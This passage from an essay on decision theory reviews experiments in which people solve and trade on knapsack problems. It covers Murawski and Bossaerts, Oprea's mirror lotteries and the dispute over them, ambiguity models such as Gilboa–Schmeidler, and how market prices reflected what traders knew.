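Murawski and Bossaerts recorded every click. In the first few steps, people tended to add the items with the most value per unit of weight, as in the greedy rule. They then swapped items to look for improvements, somewhat like the branch-and-bound method. On problems with a high Sahni-k, those who changed several items at once did better. In the ten-item knapsack, for example, a person who has the set worth 372 must remove four items and add two to reach the best set.

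People were reluctant to go back on their early choices. Most of the wrong items they removed were ones they had added recently, while wrong items from the start of an attempt usually stayed in. As a result, the further the first full set was from the best set, the further the final submission tended to be from it too. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that people forget why they chose an item and assume they had a good reason.

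Different subjects searched in different places. The average subject visited 3.6 percent of the possible sets, but the 20 subjects together visited 42 percent. So they did not all follow the same rule of thumb, and they could have learned a lot from one another.

The subjects also kept searching long after the average gain from another step had fallen to zero. Murawski and Bossaerts think this violates the economic principle that people work only until the extra gain no longer covers the extra effort. But the average can be zero even when a few steps lead to valuable discoveries, because many others lower the total, and a subject could always return to the best set they had seen. Some subjects probably also wanted to solve the puzzle for its own sake, since they had only about ten cents left to gain.

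### Missing the best option and breaking an axiom

According to Murawski and Bossaerts, these results cast doubt on decision theory, because people who can't solve an optimization problem have preferences that are "effectively incomplete". The experiment doesn't test this directly. The screen displayed the total value of each set a subject tried, so subjects could rank any of those sets. A subject who didn't find the best of hundreds of sets failed to optimize, but may still have had a complete and transitive ranking.

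The repeated attempts come closer to violating P1. If someone submits a set worth 375 and later one worth 372 from the same list of items, an observer who equates choice with preference has to conclude that the person either prefers each set to the other or is indifferent between them. Neither is plausible, because one set pays more. The observer can avoid this conclusion by treating the search as part of what the person chooses, but then the submitted set is no longer direct evidence of a preference.

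*Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity* (Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues, 2018) makes the stronger claim that the greedy rule violates P2, the sure-thing principle. Its example is a knapsack problem with three items and a weight limit of 2.

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 3.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy rule picks a and then c, for a total of 3. If item a is not available, the rule picks b, for a total of 3.5. A person who uses this rule is therefore better off with fewer items to choose from. This is a defect, but it doesn't violate P2, which concerns acts that have the same consequence in some states. The example has no uncertain states, and its two knapsack problems have different items available.

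Testing the axioms requires observing choices between bets. Suppose someone can bet that item 8 is in the best set, that it is not, or that a fair coin lands heads, with the same prize for each. A person who assigns a probability to item 8 being in the set should like at least one of the first two bets at least as much as the coin bet, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Someone who strictly prefers the coin bet to both has no such probability, regardless of how much they know about knapsack problems.

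### A gamble, ambiguity or neither

This test has the same form as an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning color is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both preferences. *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* (Whelan, 2025) says that people prefer gambles with known probabilities. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

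Decision theorists have traditionally treated computational uncertainty as a form of ambiguity too. Bossaerts disagrees in the 2026 review, arguing that when people face hard problems, their effort and results follow patterns that complexity theory helps to predict. On this account, people neither do what rational decision theory prescribes nor simply avoid the uncertainty, as ambiguity-averse people do.

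But the contrast is partly due to the tasks. People can't learn anything about Ellsberg's second urn by thinking about it, so they can only accept or avoid the bet. In a knapsack task they can reduce their uncertainty by working, and in most of the experiments they are paid to do so. A person might work hard on a knapsack when that is the task and still prefer a coin toss to a bet on item 8.

A complex risk is a bet whose chance of winning follows from the information given but takes some work to calculate. In experiments, Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich found that people treat such bets differently from simple bets with the same chances, and that their attitudes to complex risks are closely related to their attitudes to ambiguity. Jaromír Kovářík, Dan Levin and Tao Wang compared simple lotteries, more complex ones and a lottery similar to Ellsberg's second urn. They concluded that aversion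 to complexity affects choices separately from aversion to ambiguity, and that it can explain some of the behavior usually attributed to ambiguity.

If these results carry over, a hard problem can feel much like an ambiguous one to someone who has to bet on it without solving it. But complex risks still involve chance, so people may dislike them partly because they are risky and partly because they are hard to evaluate. An experimenter has to remove the risk to separate these two reasons.

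### Complicated choices without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked subjects to value sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter opened all the boxes and paid the average, which was always $22.50. Subjects chose between the boxes and a series of sure amounts, and the point where they switched gave their value for the boxes. The main experiment had 184 subjects, and 673 people took part across all versions of the experiment. Each subject valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors.

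People typically show a "fourfold pattern" when they value lotteries. They value a small chance of a gain at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less, and they do the reverse for losses. They also give losses more weight than gains of the same size. These findings were a large part of the case for prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's alternative to expected utility. Oprea found the fourfold pattern at about the same strength in the mirrors, which involved no risk. Subjects who made these errors with mirrors also tended to make them with lotteries.

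The mirrors bear more directly on Savage than the knapsack experiments do. In Savage's framework, the mirror of the 90 full boxes is the same act as a gift of $22.50, because it pays $22.50 in every state. Someone who prefers $20 to the mirror, but $22.50 to $20, has ranked the same act both below and above $20. As in the digit bet, an option that looks different from a plain gift is the same act. Here, though, a single multiplication is enough to show this, so the results concern people who find arithmetic tiresome or confusing, not problems that are hard for every known method.

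Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, dispute the result. Three quarters of the subjects made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions, and these subjects chose clearly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as subjects in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues think that many of them mistook the mirrors for lotteries, which would explain why they valued both in the same way. Among the quarter who made no mistakes, the median subject valued the mirrors at or near their true worth but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries.

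Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that the error rate fell sharply as subjects received feedback. Even among subjects who made no mistakes on the questions, the average value of the mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern. About three quarters of these subjects' errors in valuing mirrors were in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and their valuations of mirrors and lotteries were still correlated. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, separately asks whether the method for eliciting values gave subjects incentives that they could understand.

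The two sides largely agree on the numbers. Some people who understood the rules still made systematic mistakes about riskless payments, so risk is not necessary for the pattern. But the typical subject who understood the rules valued the riskless payments correctly and still valued lotteries differently from their average payoff, so difficulty with the arithmetic of the riskless payments does not explain that subject's behavior. The experiment also does not refute prospect theory as a description of how people choose between lotteries, whatever the cause of their choices.

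### Doubt that shows in choices, and doubt that doesn't

On the blog Data Colada, the critics complain that Oprea doesn't explain how complexity would produce this pattern. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible answer. It reports 30 experiments on tasks such as saving, forecasting and strategic games. In 93 percent of the experiments, subjects who were less sure of their own decisions responded less to changes in the numbers that should have mattered.

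A person might behave this way by treating their own rough calculation as imperfect evidence. Suppose they start from a guess of $12.50 for any set of boxes that contain either $25 or nothing, then average it with their calculation, weighting the guess 40 percent and the calculation 60 percent. They value a mirror worth $2.50 at 0.6 × 2.50 + 0.4 × 12.50 = $6.50, which is too high, and one worth $22.50 at $18.50, which is too low. With losses, the same rule gives −$6.50 and −$18.50, which completes the fourfold pattern. Bayes' law leads to this kind of averaging for a noisy measurement, so the person would be treating a calculation much like a gamble with a probability.

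An experiment by Robin Musolff and Florian Zimmermann (2025) had a different result. Subjects estimated the values of fictitious companies without knowing which of two models gave the right value. The models were equally likely at first, and each subject then received an imperfect signal about which one was correct. In the simple condition, subjects saw each model's estimate. In the complex condition, they had to calculate the estimates themselves, and although their stated beliefs still reflected their uncertainty about the models, they ignored it when valuing the companies.

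Suppose one model values a company at $100 and the other at $200, and a subject thinks the second is right with probability 0.7. The expected value is $170. A subject who ignores the uncertainty answers $200, as if the second model were certainly right. An observer who inferred probabilities from choices, as Savage did, would conclude that the subject has no doubts, though the subject's own statement would be better evidence of what they believe.

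In the experiments by Enke and colleagues, doubt moved people's decisions toward the middle, while in this experiment their decisions didn't reflect it. The tasks differed in what people were unsure about. People may naturally hedge when they distrust their own arithmetic, but pick one formula and stick with it when applying two takes twice the work. Neither result fits ambiguity aversion, since people didn't simply avoid the uncertain option in either case.

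### Models with more than one probability

If people do prefer a coin toss to betting either way on item 8, several existing models can represent their choices. The best known comes from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who replace Savage's single probability measure with a set C of them. The value of an act f is its lowest expected utility over this set:

V(f) = min Σ p(s)·U(f(s)), where the minimum is over all p in C.

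Suppose a person thinks the chance that item 8 is in the best set is between 0.2 and 0.6, and values a ticket by its lowest chance of paying. A ticket that pays $1 if item 8 is in the set is worth 20 cents to them. A ticket that pays $1 if it is not is worth 40 cents, because the lowest chance of that is 0.4. A ticket that pays $1 on a fair coin flip is worth 50 cents, more than either. Yet the two item 8 tickets together are worth $1, since one of them is certain to pay.

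A single non-additive measure of belief, like those in Shafer's theory, can produce the same prices. The person has a confidence of 0.2 that item 8 is in the set, 0.4 that it is not, and 1 that one or the other is true. The missing 0.4 reflects how little they know.

Valenzuela-Stookey's model of complex acts instead predicts that the person will become cautious only about something like a fund that holds different amounts of all ten securities. A ticket on item 8 counts as simple because it has only two possible payoffs. An experimenter could therefore compare the models by offering single tickets and mixed funds on the same knapsack.

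All three models change the rule for evaluating acts but keep Savage's states. To apply them to the ten-item knapsack, a theorist still has to include states in which items 2, 5 and 8 are not the best set. The models also don't explain how long people search or why they fail to find the best set when Sahni-k is high. Bossaerts and colleagues object that theories of this type still assume optimal behavior and only replace expected utility with another quantity.

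### Trading in the contents of a knapsack

Markets let experimenters put prices on people's uncertainty. *Promoting Intellectual Discovery* (Meloso, Copic and Bossaerts, 2009) compared two ways of rewarding people for solving knapsack problems. Under the prize system, the first person to find the best set won $66. Under the market system, everyone received cash and an equal number of shares in each item, which they could trade. At the end, each share in an item from the best set paid $1. People who thought they knew the solution could try to profit by buying shares in its items and selling the others.

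In the market, 27 percent of subjects reported the best set, compared with 17 percent under the prize system. But traders had 14 minutes, while those competing for the prize had seven and were told as soon as somebody won. When the experimenters doubled the time for the prize and announced the winner only at the end, the difference was no longer significant. So there is no strong evidence that trading itself helped people find the solution, although they did no worse with it than with the prize.

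People traded a lot, which is consistent with Savage's theory. In an earlier version, *Executing Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Meloso, Bossaerts and Copic (2006) argued that Bayesian theory can't make sense of these results, partly because of this trading. Everyone had the same information about the items, so if someone offers to buy your share in item 8, you might suspect that they have worked out that it belongs in the best set, and refuse to sell. This argument assumes that people start with the same probabilities and expect each other to reason well. Savage requires neither, so two people who obey all his axioms can disagree about item 8 and be happy to trade.

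Differences in people's answers might even help a market work. Suppose two shoppers each have $10 and badly want the only piano for sale. At any price up to $10 both want to buy it, and above $10 neither can, so no price matches supply and demand. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues study markets with this problem in *How computational complexity can restore general equilibrium in markets with indivisible goods*. Prices in these markets can settle when the best basket of goods is hard to work out, because people with identical tastes then put in different amounts of effort and want different baskets, which spreads out the demand.

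### What the prices revealed

In a 2018 experiment by Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues, 78 students in four sessions traded securities on the items of five knapsack problems. They started each problem with 25 Australian dollars and 12 shares. They had up to 15 minutes and could try out sets of items on a separate screen. At least one person in every session found the best set, so the solution was always available to the market. The share of traders who found it fell from 60 percent at a Sahni-k of 0 to 6 percent at a Sahni-k of 4.

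The prices reflected little of this knowledge. One security moved between 25 and 95 cents, stood at 60 cents near the end and turned out to be worthless. To measure the quality of the prices, the experimenters drew items at random, using the prices as probabilities, until the knapsack was full. They then counted how many items were correctly included or left out.

| Sahni-k of the problem | Items that the prices placed correctly |
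|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 52% |

A random guess about each item would be right half the time, so the prices were almost useless at the highest level. They got worse as Sahni-k rose, but not as the number of full sets rose, which suggests that Sahni-k measures something other than how much there is to search.

The average trader's own set scored higher than the market at every level, and significantly higher in three of the five problems. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the market. If every right item cost 80 cents and every wrong one 20 cents, a person could find the best set by taking the most expensive items, but random draws based on those prices would often include a wrong item. The prices may therefore have contained more information than the score suggests.

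Traders who had found the best set earned an average of $8.21 per problem, compared with $5.11 for the others, and the top earner in each problem was always someone who had found it. The others also learned from the prices. When an item's security was cheap, people who had wrongly packed that item in the first two minutes were more likely to take it out, especially if the security was heavily traded. So the market helped people overcome the reluctance to revisit early choices that Murawski and Bossaerts had found in people working alone.

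Prices like these would also let researchers test coherence without knowing the solution. In the ten-item knapsack, items 6, 7 and 8 together weigh 277, over the limit of 265, so at most two of their securities can pay. If the three prices totaled more than $2, anyone who held all three would be certain to profit by selling them. A market that regularly allowed this would be incoherent by de Finetti's test, not merely wrong about the best set.

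*Resource allocation, computational complexity, and market design* (2024) reports three experiments in which a full range of securities led to noisy prices and knowledge spread poorly. When there was only one carefully chosen security for each problem, its price was accurate and many more people benefited from what others had found. In 2018, the experimenters had expected a separate security for each item to be the best way to share knowledge, but these later results suggest otherwise.

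Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues trace the idea to computer science in *Computational Complexity and Asset Pricing*. Theorists in that field study how much easier a problem becomes with an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers one type of question immediately. A reliable price can also make a trader's problem easier. In the ten-item knapsack, for example, 47 of the 82 full sets don't contain item 2. A trader who learns from a single price that item 2 belongs in the best set can ignore those 47 and consider only the other 35.
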